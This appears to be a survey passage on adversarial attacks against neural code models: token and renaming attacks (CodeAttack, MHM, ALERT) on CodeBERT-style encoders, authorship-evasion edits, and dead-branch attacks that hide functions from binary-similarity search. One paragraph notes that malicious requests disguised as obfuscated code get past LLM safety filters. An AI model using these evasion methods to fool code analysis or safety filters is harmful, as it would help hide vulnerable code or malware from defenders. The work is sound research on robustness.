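Here $o'_t$ are the scores with the token hidden. The tokens with the largest $I_i$ matter most, so the attack replaces them first. For each token, CodeBERT suggests 50 tokens that would fit the context. The attack discards those of a different type (it won't replace a keyword with a variable name, for example) and tries the rest until the summary is bad enough. It may change up to 40% of the tokens.

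On PHP functions, BLEU fell by almost half:

| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after | Success rate | Queries | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 82.8% | 315 | 10.1 |
| CodeBERT | 19.8 | 10.9 | 88.3% | 204 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa | 19.1 | 11.0 | 87.5% | 183 | 2.6 |

CodeT5 needed about four times as many changes as the others. Jha and Reddy attribute its greater resistance to its pretraining, which includes recovering hidden variable names.

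These results aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because CodeAttack doesn't preserve what the program does. It can add or remove an operator, which Jha and Reddy liken to a typo. It also replaces tokens position by position, so a variable can have a new name in one line and its old name in the next. Three annotators judged only 70% of the edited C# samples, 60% of the Java samples and 76% of the Python samples syntactically correct.

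Some of the measured damage may therefore reflect real changes in the code. For example, if an edit turns `a + b` into `a - b`, a summary that mentions subtraction is right but still loses points. CodeAttack does show that a few typos can spoil a summary, which matters to anyone who runs such a model on unfinished code.

### Large language models

Researchers are still studying attacks that combine different kinds of edit. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), for instance, describes an attack that pairs structural edits with renaming and needs no gradients.

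Most recent evidence on large language models comes from tasks other than summarising. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) found that in code generation, inserting comments at random places in the input could make the generated code fail its tests, even though comments have no effect on execution. The study attributes such failures to over-reliance on surface patterns of tokens. Models trained on a single programming language were often more robust than multilingual ones. One of the more robust models, CodeGen-2B-mono, dates from 2022 and is very small by current standards, so the finding may not apply to today's largest models.

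Unfamiliar attacks are also a concern for language models' safety filters. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes how attackers get past these filters by disguising malicious requests as obfuscated code. The main defence is again to train on obfuscated examples. According to the survey, if the training doesn't include a wide enough range of correct edits, the model may fail against new strategies or get worse on ordinary code.

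A single attack also does not rank models reliably. *EVALOOOP* (2025) ran three attacks on several large language models that write short Python programs, and found that the ranking can depend on the attack. A model that looks robust against renaming may be vulnerable to a different edit.

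## Classifying programs and finding clones

A function can have several reasonable names or summaries, but a judge can check whether a program solves a contest problem by running it. Contest programs therefore make convenient test data for encoders. In program classification, the model has to tell which problem on a fixed list a program solves. In clone detection, it has to search a pool of programs for the ones that solve the same problem as a given program. (Clones among compiled functions, which have usually lost their variable names, come in the next section.)

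### Test data from programming contests

The standard benchmark, POJ-104, contains 52,000 C and C++ programs that users submitted to an online judge, with 500 solutions to each of 104 problems. The much larger *CodeNet* (2021) has over 14 million programs in 55 languages and includes sample inputs and outputs for 98.5% of the programs. Researchers mostly use three subsets, Java250, Python800 and C++1400, each named after its language and number of problems.

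Classification is scored by accuracy. For clone detection, the usual score is mean average precision at R, or MAP@R. If $R$ other programs in the pool solve the same problem as the query, only the first $R$ results count:

$$\text{MAP@}R = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P(i)\,r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if result $i$ is a true clone and 0 otherwise, and $P(i)$ is the share of true clones among the first $i$ results. If the pool contains four clones and the search finds them at ranks one and three only, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 42%. The benchmark averages this score over all queries.

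A classifier assigns every program to one of the problems it was trained on, even when the program solves none of them. Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, tried to detect such outsiders, using POJ-104 for the known problems and C programs from CodeNet as the outsiders. Rejecting programs on which the classifier had low confidence worked poorly for a tree-based classifier, because a threshold that caught 95% of the outsiders also rejected 99.7% of the POJ-104 programs. Bui then trained the classifier to give the two groups clearly different scores, and the false rejections disappeared. But the outsiders in training and testing both came from CodeNet, so the classifier may only have learned to distinguish the two collections.

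### From tree convolution to transformers

POJ-104 comes from the work on TBCNN, the tree-based convolutional network of *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing* (2014). TBCNN slides a small window over the syntax tree, much as an image network slides one over pixels. At each step, the window covers a node and its children. Because a node can have any number of children, the network learns one weight matrix for the leftmost child and one for the rightmost, and blends them for the children in between, instead of learning a separate matrix for each position. A pooling step then reduces the results from all windows to a vector of the same length for any tree.

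ASTNN, from 2019, splits the syntax tree into one small tree per statement, computes a vector for each, and runs a recurrent network over the sequence of vectors. The later models CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT both have 12 layers and accept up to 512 tokens. GraphCodeBERT is also pretrained to predict the edges of the data-flow graph.

| Encoder | Accuracy on POJ-104 |
|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 84.8% |
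| LSTM | 92.9% |
| TBCNN | 94.0% |
| ASTNN | 98.2% |
| CodeBERT | 98.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.7% |

The figures come from several papers that prepared the data in different ways, so small gaps between them mean little. On this measure, the task was nearly solved by 2019.

### MHM, a random walk through variable names

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, attacked the LSTM and ASTNN with the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM). Metropolis-Hastings is a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It moves at random from one candidate to the next, accepting or rejecting each move so that it visits more probable candidates more often. In MHM the candidates are versions of one program with different identifier names, and the distribution gives more weight to versions for which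 the model assigns the correct label a low probability.

Each iteration has three stages:

1. Pick at random one of the variables or functions that the program defines.
2. Pick at random a new name from the vocabulary that the program doesn't already use. The proposal is to rename every occurrence.
3. Run the model on the renamed program and accept or reject the proposal.

If $C(x)[y]$ is the probability of the correct label $y$ for the current program $x$, and $x'$ is the renamed one, the chance of acceptance is

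$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1 - C(x')[y]}{1 - C(x)[y]}\right\}.$$

The full Metropolis-Hastings rule also includes the probabilities of proposing the step and its reverse. Zhang and colleagues treat these as equal, so they cancel.

| Probability of the correct label, before and after | Ratio | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 | 100% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 | 50% |
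| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 | 86% |

The attack always accepts a renaming that lowers the model's probability for the correct class. It sometimes accepts one that raises this probability, so the walk can continue from a program where no single renaming would lower it further. It accepts such increases less readily when the model is confident than when it is in doubt. The attack succeeds when the walk reaches a program that the model misclassifies.

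MHM is a black-box attack, but its acceptance rule needs the probability of the correct label for every proposal, so it wouldn't work against a service that returned only a label.

### Success rates on POJ-104

Zhang and colleagues prepared POJ-104 by removing comments and macros and replacing all strings and numbers with placeholders. Names were thus nearly the only text left that a programmer had chosen. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified test programs for each model:

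| Attack | Model | Misled the model | Valid code among these | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | LSTM | 92.5% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| MHM | LSTM | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| MHM | ASTNN | 92.1% | 100% | 92.1% |

GeneticAttack, the baseline, was designed for English and replaces individual words without regard to the rules of C. It misled the LSTM more often than MHM did, but nearly nine in ten of its successful examples were no longer valid programs. It couldn't attack ASTNN, which has to parse its input first.

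ASTNN was more accurate than the LSTM but easier to mislead. If the 1,000 programs are representative, accuracy under attack was about 27% for the LSTM and 8% for ASTNN. Like code2vec, ASTNN evidently relies on names, even though it is built around the syntax tree. It also had a larger vocabulary, about 8,900 entries compared with the LSTM's 5,000, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify why ASTNN was easier to mislead.

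One successful edit renamed `sushu` to `maxindex`. *Sushu* is the romanized Chinese word for prime number, and programmers who use it are probably solving a problem about primes. Zhang and colleagues call such a name a useful but non-robust feature. It predicts the label well on ordinary code, but anyone can change it without changing what the program does. Learning such names improves a model's benchmark score because the training and test programs solve the same 104 problems on the same platform.

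Adversarial training reduced MHM's success rate from 71.3% to 46.4% on the LSTM and from 92.1% to 54.7% on ASTNN. The new models were trained from scratch on the roughly 39,000 original training programs plus 2,000 MHM examples. Accuracy on unedited programs rose by 1.1 points for the LSTM and hardly changed for ASTNN. Adding about 5% more data therefore prevented a third or more of the successful attacks, but MHM still succeeded about half the time. With more adversarial examples, the models tended to become more robust but less accurate.

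MHM also works on pretrained encoders. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) found that it beat a rival method called WIR-Random in every comparison, and that changing a single identifier was often enough. In clone detection, names inside `for`, `if` and `try` statements were the most effective targets. Asgari and colleagues describe a later version of MHM that uses gradients to propose better names. MHM samples names without regard to meaning, so they are conspicuous. This drawback prompted the ALERT attack of *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), discussed below under vulnerability detection.

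### Pulling variants of a program together

Unlike adversarial training, contrastive training acts on the embedding itself and needs no labels. It adjusts the encoder so that the vectors of a program and an edited variant move closer together, while the vectors of other programs move away. If this worked perfectly, edits of the kinds used in training would not change a program's vector, so they could not affect any later step that uses it.

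ContraCode did this for JavaScript, using a compiler to generate the variants. ContraBERT applied the idea to two existing encoders, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, to produce ContraBERT_C and ContraBERT_G. Both train on pairs of code and comment. ContraBERT's nine edits include renaming variables and functions, reordering statements and inserting dead code (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025, *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*). He et al. object that some of the nine can change what the code does or break its syntax. An encoder trained to match such edited code with the original learns to ignore differences that matter.

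Their own method, invariant pretraining, continues training a released encoder on Java and Python functions without comments. It uses six edits: renaming variables to random strings, turning for-loops into while-loops and vice versa, two ways of rewriting increments, and swapping the branches of an `if`. It applies only the three suitable edits to Python. Some training pairs consist of the same code twice, with a different 15% of the tokens hidden in each copy. These pairs are easy to match, but a function and its renamed variant are harder to match because they may share few tokens.

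### A batch with the same function twice

ContraCode and ContraBERT use a loss called InfoNCE, which gives each program one partner to move towards and treats everything else as a stranger. The trouble starts when one function appears in the training batch more than once. He and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of four functions, A, B, C and A again. With one variant of each, the batch has eight vectors:

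| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | A | B | C | A | A | B | C | A |
| Version | original | original | original | original | variant | variant | variant | variant |

Under InfoNCE, the vector at position 0 has only one partner, at position 4. The loss pushes it away from the vectors at positions 3 and 7, although they represent the same function. Invariant pretraining instead computes an identifier from each function's original source and treats all vectors with the same identifier as partners. The vector at position 0 then has three partners, at positions 3, 4 and 7, while the vector at position 1 has one, at position 5.

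For a vector $z_i$ with the set of partners $P(i)$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}.$$

All vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, which magnifies differences in similarity. The contrastive loss $L_{con}$ is the average of $\ell_i$ over the batch, and the total is

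$$L = \frac{L_{MLM}(X) + L_{MLM}(X^{inv})}{2} + \alpha L_{con},$$

where $L_{MLM}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden tokens, $X$ holds the original functions, $X^{inv}$ their variants, and $\alpha$ is 1.

A made-up case shows the difference between the two losses. Suppose the vector at position 0 has a similarity of 0.9 to all three other copies of A and 0.3 to B and C. Now training moves the copies at positions 3 and 7 away, until their similarity is also 0.3:

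| Loss at position 0 | Copies at 3 and 7 close (0.9) | Copies at 3 and 7 far (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| Several partners | 1.10 | 4.01 |

When a batch contains several variants of one function, InfoNCE rewards the encoder for separating them, while the other loss penalises this heavily. Such collisions would be rare in a large, varied corpus with one variant per function, but they happen often here because He et al. apply several edits to each function. The paper doesn't compare the two losses on the same encoder, so how much this correction matters in practice is unknown.

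### What invariant pretraining recovers

For testing, He and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder as usual and then applied all six edits in sequence to the test programs. No encoder had trained on such combinations. Each cell gives MAP@R for clone detection on the original and the edited test set.

| Encoder | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ-104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 77.3 / 51.2 | 83.7 / 62.2 | 56.2 / 25.6 | 85.5 / 56.0 |
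| with invariant pretraining | 82.4 / 59.3 | 85.6 / 70.6 | 57.8 / 31.4 | 88.8 / 62.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 82.2 / 53.5 | 86.1 / 65.9 | 58.8 / 30.3 | 84.1 / 58.6 |
| with invariant pretraining | 84.4 / 62.3 | 86.7 / 73.9 | 59.2 / 33.7 | 90.7 / 67.3 |
| ContraBERT_C | 82.2 / 49.6 | 85.6 / 63.4 | 57.7 / 27.1 | 89.6 / 62.8 |
| with invariant pretraining | 82.6 / 60.7 | 86.2 / 74.3 | 58.1 / 32.1 | 89.3 / 63.5 |
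| ContraBERT_G | 83.5 / 53.8 | 86.0 / 66.0 | 59.2 / 29.1 | 90.8 / 64.2 |
| with invariant pretraining | 84.5 / 62.2 | 86.3 / 74.6 | 59.2 / 33.1 | 91.3 / 68.6 |

The edits lowered the four original encoders' scores by 20 to 33 points. ContraBERT's earlier contrastive training helped on POJ-104, where its two versions scored 6 to 7 points higher on edited programs than the encoders they started from. It made almost no difference on the CodeNet subsets, and ContraBERT_C did slightly worse than CodeBERT on edited Java. CodeSage, a larger encoder with 1.3 billion parameters, was no more robust and dropped from 72.4 to 25.9 on Java250.

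Invariant pretraining raised the score on edited programs in all 16 comparisons, by a median of 8.1 points and at most 11.0. It also helped on C++, although the extra training used only Java and Python. He and colleagues attribute this to features the languages share, such as loops, branches and many keywords.

The edits did more damage on classification, and invariant pretraining brought smaller gains. CodeBERT's accuracy on POJ-104 fell from 98.5% to 51.0%. Because it had classified nearly every original program correctly, the attack success rate must be between 48% and 50%, meaning that the edits turned about half of its correct answers wrong without any search. Invariant pretraining raised accuracy on the edited programs to 53.7%. Across all 16 comparisons, the median gain was 3.6 points. The largest was 19.2 points, for CodeBERT on Python800, which the paper describes as an outlier.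 The gains may be smaller because classifiers are fine-tuned on the same problems they later have to recognise, which rewards them for relearning that `sushu` means primes.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they recover less than half of the loss on edited programs. The median gain is 29.6% of the original drop for clone detection and 8.7% for classification. These shares overstate the improvement in invariance, because some of the gain comes from a better encoder overall. On POJ-104, GraphCodeBERT gained 8.7 points on edited programs but also 6.6 points on unedited ones, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 25.5 to 23.3 points.

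They name the contrastive loss as the main source of the gains, and tested this by training CodeBERT on the same original and edited functions without it:

| Edited test set | CodeBERT | Extra training, no contrastive loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 51.2 | 56.1 | 59.3 |
| Python800 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
| C++1400 | 25.6 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| POJ-104 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 62.0 |

The contrastive loss accounts for about three quarters of the improvement on POJ-104. On the CodeNet subsets, training without it, by predicting hidden tokens in original and edited code, still produces between half and three quarters of the improvement. A control with extra training on unedited code alone would show how much of that gain comes from the edits. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

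The extra training takes about 80 hours on one high-end GPU, which is worth doing once for an encoder that many people will use. But the test edits belong to the same six kinds as the training edits, and He and colleagues claim invariance only to those. For a short, known list of edits, a preprocessor would be simpler. It could turn every for-loop that meets the conditions into a while-loop, write all increments the same way and number the variables in order of appearance, so that most variants of a program become identical before they reach the encoder. Numbering the variables would lose the information in good names, as hiding names did for code2vec. Learned invariance would have a clear advantage if it carried over to edits that nobody had listed, but this hasn't been tested. Nor has it been tested against a search like MHM's, which looks for real names that mislead the model, whereas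 invariant pretraining used random strings.

### Hiding who wrote the code

Authorship attribution is also a classification task, but the classes are programmers instead of programming problems. Investigators use it in plagiarism and copyright disputes, and an author who wants to stay anonymous has a reason to attack it. Dipongkor and colleagues collected 4,753 accepted solutions by 198 authors from LeetCode, a programming exercise site, and fine-tuned seven pretrained models to identify the author of each solution. The best model was right 74% of the time.

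The researchers then had GPT-4 apply 28 kinds of edit, one at a time, to the correctly attributed solutions, and submitted the results to LeetCode. Only 42% of the 114,016 edited programs passed the site's tests. After further checks that GPT-4 had made the requested edit and no other, 35,498 remained, or 31% of all the edited programs.

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate | On solutions that all but Code Llama got right |
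|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 56.6% | not reported |
| PbNN (based on code2vec) | not reported | 42.2% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 15.7% | 11.0% |

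Contrastive training helped here too, but only by one or two points. Dipongkor and colleagues report a clearer benefit for renaming and for reordering statements, both of which ContraBERT's training includes. This fits the results of He and colleagues, where protection was also tied to the edits used in training.

The small encoders resisted adversarial edits better than the larger models. Dipongkor and colleagues measured how much each kind of token contributed to the predictions. The small encoders' predictions depended on many kinds, while the larger models' depended mainly on a few, such as keywords in Code Llama and identifiers in UniXcoder. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, because an edit does more damage when it changes the tokens a model relies on most. But the eight models compared also differ in training, and the researchers could fine-tune only part of Code Llama.

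These low rates depend on a weak attacker. GPT-4 made each edit without regard to the model's answer, and its renamings succeeded 18% to 25% of the time on the five smaller pretrained models. When ALERT chose the new names for the same five models, including both ContraBERTs, it succeeded 67% to 80% of the time. ALERT also had access to the underlying pretrained networks. Still, the benefit of contrastive training is small compared with the difference between an attacker that searches and one that doesn't.

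An authorship model also benefits from invariance only up to a point, because naming habits and a preference for one kind of loop help identify an author. An encoder that ignored these features entirely would be immune to edits that change them, but it would lose much of its evidence.

### Embedding what a program does when it runs

The encoders described so far read a program's text. Another approach runs the program and embeds its execution trace, the sequence of values that the variables take. For the function that adds up prices, the inputs 3 and 5 give `sum` the values 0, 3 and 8. Neither renaming `sum` to `socket` nor turning the loop into a while-loop changes these values. An encoder that reads only the values is therefore immune to MHM.

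Wang, Singh and Su introduced embeddings of this kind in 2018 to recognise the mistakes in students' programs, and reported higher accuracy than with encoders based on tokens or syntax trees. LiGer, a later model by Wang and Su, combines runtime values with the statements that produced them, so it can learn from fewer runs. One of its tests was COSET, a benchmark of programs that experts labelled by what the code does. COSET also includes a set of edits for finding where a model fails. However, higher accuracy on ordinary programs doesn't show that a model is robust, and LiGer still depends partly on the program's text because it uses statements.

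Using traces also allows new attacks. An attacker can change the trace without changing the output by adding a variable that counts up and down during a loop, or by splitting one calculation into several steps with intermediate values. Two solutions to the same problem can also have different traces. Bubble sort and quicksort return the same array but move its elements in a different order, so the encoder still has to learn to group them together.

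The main obstacle is that the program has to run. Contest programs are easy to run because they are complete and CodeNet supplies inputs for nearly all of them. A function from a repository may need libraries, a database or a particular kind of object before it does anything. Code from an unknown source needs a sandbox, and long loops produce very long traces. Code that the chosen inputs never reach doesn't appear in the trace, so someone could hide something there. Running programs is also slower than using a small encoder. Dipongkor and colleagues measured about two to three milliseconds per prediction for the small encoders, and just compiling a program usually takes longer than that.

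## Comparing compiled functions

The encoders described so far all work on source code. Commercial software, device firmware and malware are usually available only as machine code. The compiler has typically discarded the names of variables and functions, so renaming a variable no longer helps an attacker.

The main task for encoders of machine code is to find compiled functions built from the same source. For example, after someone finds a security flaw in a function from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, a router's firmware may still contain an old copy of that function. An analyst without the router's source code can check by compiling the flawed function and searching the firmware for similar ones. Analysts also use such searches to recognise library code in unknown programs and to group malware samples that share code.

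### How compilers change a function

*How Machine Learning Is Solving the Binary Function Similarity Problem* (Marcelli, Graziano and colleagues, 2022) counts two functions as similar if they come from the same source code, whatever the compiler, settings or processor. Such functions can look very different. For a C version of the function that adds up prices, a compiler with optimisation switched off typically keeps `sum` in memory, and reads and writes it on every pass through the loop. At a high optimisation level, it may keep `sum` in a register, add several prices with one instruction and unroll the loop. An ARM processor needs different instructions altogether.

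Marcelli and colleagues measured these effects separately using Catalog1, a fuzzy hash that applies a fixed, untrained rule to give similar byte sequences similar signatures. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity than a non-matching one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| The only difference | AUC of Catalog1 |
|---|---|
| Compiler version | 0.99 |
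| Optimisation level | 0.92 |
| Compiler (GCC or Clang) | 0.85 |
| 32-bit or 64-bit code | 0.76 |
| Processor architecture | 0.43 |

When the compiler, its version and the optimisation level could all differ, the AUC fell to 0.73. This result bears on a dispute about whether the task needs neural networks. In *Revisiting Binary Code Similarity Analysis using Interpretable Feature Engineering and Lessons Learned*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) criticised the field's reliance on uninterpretable machine learning and argued that hand-picked features can do as well. Marcelli and colleagues object that the paper's tests changed one factor at a time, a setting in which even a fuzzy hash is effective.

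### Gemini, SAFE and graph matching networks

*Neural Network-based Graph Embedding for Cross-Platform Binary Code Similarity Detection* (Xu et al., 2017) introduced Gemini, which works on a function's control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, stretches of instructions that always run from start to end, and its edges are the possible jumps between them. Gemini describes each block by eight numbers, some based on its instructions, such as the number of arithmetic instructions, and others on its place in the graph. A graph neural network then combines the blocks into one vector for the function. Because Gemini only counts instructions, swapping two of them within a block or using a different register doesn't change the vector.

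The encoder in *SAFE* (2018) ignores the graph and processes the instructions in order. It replaces memory addresses and large constants with placeholders, and looks up a word2vec vector for each instruction. A recurrent network then runs over the sequence in both directions. Attention weights the instructions several times over, so that each pass can pick out a different aspect of the function, and a small network turns the result into the embedding. Training uses pairs of functions and minimises

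$$J = \sum_i \big(\cos(f_1^{(i)}, f_2^{(i)}) - y_i\big)^2 + \lVert A A^{\top} - I \rVert_F,$$

where $y_i$ is the similarity that pair $i$ should have and $A$ holds the attention weights, with one row per pass. The second term discourages the passes from all concentrating on the same instructions.

A graph matching network (GMN), described by Li, Gu and colleagues in *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects* (2019), processes two graphs together. It passes messages between neighbouring nodes and uses attention to compare each node with the nodes of the other graph. It can therefore account for a block in one function that has no counterpart in the other. But a function has no embedding of its own, because its vector depends on the function it is compared with. Gemini and SAFE can compute the vectors of a million functions once and reuse them for every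 search, while a GMN has to run again for every pair. Li and colleagues also built an ordinary graph network that gives each function a fixed vector.

### Testing the models on the same data

Before 2022, papers on this task used different data, scores and ways of choosing function pairs, so their results were hard to compare. Marcelli and colleagues rebuilt most of the leading methods in a common framework. They compiled seven open-source projects with eight compiler versions and five optimisation levels for six types of processor, and trained the models on the result. In the search test, each query had one true match among 101 candidates.

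The table gives the AUC and the share of searches that rank the true match first. In the left column, every compilation setting can differ. The right column uses a second dataset, where only the optimisation level differs.

| Model | Any setting differs | Only optimisation differs |
|---|---|---|
| GMN | 0.86 / 45% | 0.97 / 66% |
| Graph network of Li and colleagues | 0.87 / 44% | 0.95 / 57% |
| Gemini | 0.81 / 28% | 0.93 / 47% |
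| SAFE | 0.81 / 16% | 0.91 / 26% |
| Catalog1 | 0.55 / 9% | 0.86 / 42% |

The graph networks of Li and colleagues did best, and the version with fixed vectors was nearly as accurate as the much slower GMN. Simple counts of the 200 most common operations worked about as well as Gemini's hand-designed features. SAFE had the same AUC as Gemini in the harder test but was much worse at ranking the true match first. When only the optimisation level differed, even the fuzzy hash was better at this than SAFE.

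Real searches are probably harder than these tests, because Marcelli and colleagues turned off inlining, where a compiler copies one function's body into another, and left out functions with fewer than five basic blocks.

The researchers also looked for known OpenSSL flaws in the firmware of a Netgear router with a 32-bit ARM processor. The firmware contained four of the vulnerable functions. The table shows where each model ranked them for each processor the researchers compiled the query for.

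| Model | Query compiled for ARM | Query compiled for x86 |
|---|---|---|
| GMN | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Graph network of Li and colleagues | 4, 1, 1, 44 | 3, 32, 1, 18 |
| Gemini | 356, 2, 1, 77 | 432, 3, 1, 155 |
| SAFE | 19, 1, 15, 6 | 5, 77, 9, 28 |

An analyst using Gemini who checked the top ten results would miss two of the four flaws, even with a query for the right processor and even though nobody had tried to hide them.

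### Attacks with dead branches

Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, studied what happens when someone does try. In an untargeted attack, the edited function $f_{adv}$ should no longer resemble the original $f_1$. This would hide a plagiarised function or an old version with a known flaw. In a targeted attack, $f_{adv}$ should resemble a chosen function $f_2$, for instance a harmless one on a list of trusted code. The attacks succeed if

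$$\text{sim}(f_1, f_{adv}) \le 0.5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{sim}(f_{adv}, f_2) \ge 0.8,$$

respectively.

Capozzi and colleagues list edits that leave the control-flow graph unchanged, such as reordering independent instructions, replacing instructions with equivalent ones and exchanging registers. Other edits change the graph by splitting blocks, merging them or adding dead branches, which are blocks behind a condition that is never true. Their experiments use only dead branches because these affect all three models, whereas reordering instructions or exchanging registers barely affects Gemini and the GMN.

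The black-box attack adds one instruction at a time. At each step, it tries many instructions in many places, queries the model for the new similarity each time, and usually keeps the best choice. A version called Spatial Greedy speeds this up by using its own instruction embeddings to concentrate on instructions that resemble those that have already worked. The white-box attack uses the model's gradient to choose what goes into the dead branches.

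The next table gives the attacks' success rates on 500 functions or pairs of functions. The numbers in brackets are the average number of instructions added in successful attacks. The black-box attack could add up to 60 instructions, and the white-box results are for the most successful setting.

| Model | Untargeted, black-box | Untargeted, white-box | Targeted, black-box | Targeted, white-box |
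|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53.9% (11) | 39.5% (117) | 27.5% (44) | 31.6% (134) |
| GMN | 91.6% (4) | 84.6% (860) | 59.7% (28) | 38.3% (351) |
| SAFE | 90.6% (8) | 88.4% (36) | 60.7% (25) | 21.8% (39) |

Adding about four instructions to a function is enough to stop the GMN, the most accurate model in the firmware search, from recognising it. Gemini is less accurate but more robust. Targeted attacks are harder against every model, and their success depends on the pair of functions. When the two functions were of similar length, the black-box success rate against SAFE rose to 83.4%, while the rates against Gemini and the GMN fell somewhat.

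Knowing the model's weights mostly didn't help, probably for the same reason that gradients are hard to use on variable names. The white-box attack can produce impossible results, such as a negative number of instructions, and has to round them to possible ones. When Capozzi and colleagues dropped that requirement, the success rate rose to between 86% and 100%, but the results no longer corresponded to real programs. The black-box attack only tries real instructions, so it doesn't need to round. A better rounding method could well make the white-box attack the stronger of the two.

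To save time, Capozzi and colleagues simulated the added instructions in the models' input instead of recompiling each function, after checking that this gave comparable similarities. They also did not disguise the conditions on the dead branches, so a defender might remove many of these branches by simplifying the code first. But they compared each edited function with its exact original, compiled with the same settings. A defender's reference copy will often come from another compiler and start out less similar, which should make an untargeted attack easier.

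### Compiler variation and deliberate edits

Capozzi and colleagues chose their thresholds after measuring similarity on unedited code. Matching pairs averaged 0.79 (standard deviation 0.15), and non-matching pairs averaged 0.37 (standard deviation 0.17). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 3% of matching pairs would fall below 0.5 without an attack. Adding dead branches pushes between 54% and 92% of functions below 0.5.

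Ordinary compiler variation can still make a search through a large program fail. On the same assumption, about 0.7% of unrelated functions would score above 0.79 and so rank above a typical true match. That is less than one function in a pool of 100 but about 35 in a library of 5,000. Compiler variation thus causes errors mostly because many unrelated functions score higher by chance, while an attacker can make the true match itself score too low to be found.

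The difference probably comes from training. The models learn from pairs of functions compiled with different settings, so they learn to ignore the changes those settings cause, but compilers rarely produce blocks of pointless instructions chosen to lower a similarity score. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because a change of optimisation level can alter most of a function's instructions, while an attack on the GMN adds only four. Adding functions with dead branches to the training pairs would test whether training is the cause.

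Compiler variation also hinders the attacker. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that tries to make a function resemble four versions of a target, built with two compilers at two optimisation levels. The attack estimates which instructions most affect the model's output and edits the code there. One of the models was jTrans, a newer transformer-based encoder. In a pool of 128 functions, the attack brought at least one version of the target into the top five in 91% of cases, two versions in 24%, three in 2% and all four in none. A defender who requires a match with several compiled versions of a trusted function would therefore be much harder to deceive.

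The 91% also exaggerates what the attack achieved, because 49% of the functions met this criterion before any edit. A pool of 512 functions leaves less room for such accidents:

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| jTrans | 12% | 54% |
| SAFE | 8% | 47% |
| Gemini | 23% | 28% |
| GMN | 16% | 24% |

The attack clearly works on the two sequence models but adds only five to eight points on the two graph models. In a case study of five recent OpenSSL flaws, it raised the vulnerable functions' average similarity to a harmless target from 0.869 to 0.917. The change is modest because the average function in the pool already scored 0.876, and the similarity scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a search would have missed the flaws.

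### Newer encoders and possible defences

CodeCMR, from the Chinese company Tencent, was the most accurate model in the tests of Marcelli and colleagues. It combines a function's control-flow graph with the strings and numbers the function uses. On part of the data, it ranked the true match first in 83% of searches, compared with 52% for the graph network of Li and colleagues. But CodeCMR's own developers ran this test, and Marcelli and colleagues call for independent confirmation. They didn't test any models against an attacker.

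*Fool Me If You Can* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares six models, including two transformers, Trex and BinShot, on edited programs. The table shows recall, the share of matching pairs that the model recognises, before and after two of the paper's edits. In-place rewriting substitutes and reorders instructions and exchanges registers, while block reordering moves whole basic blocks to other positions in the file. Neither edit involves a search for the most harmful version.

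| Model | In-place rewriting | Block reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Genius (Gemini's predecessor) | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| SAFE | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Asm2Vec | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| Trex | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
| BinShot | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

BinShot is the best model on unedited code but by far the worst on edited code. It doesn't use the control-flow graph, so moving the blocks gives it an unfamiliar sequence even though every jump still leads to the same place. Block reordering hardly affects Gemini, but in-place rewriting makes it lose a third of its matches, probably because substituted instructions change the counts it uses.

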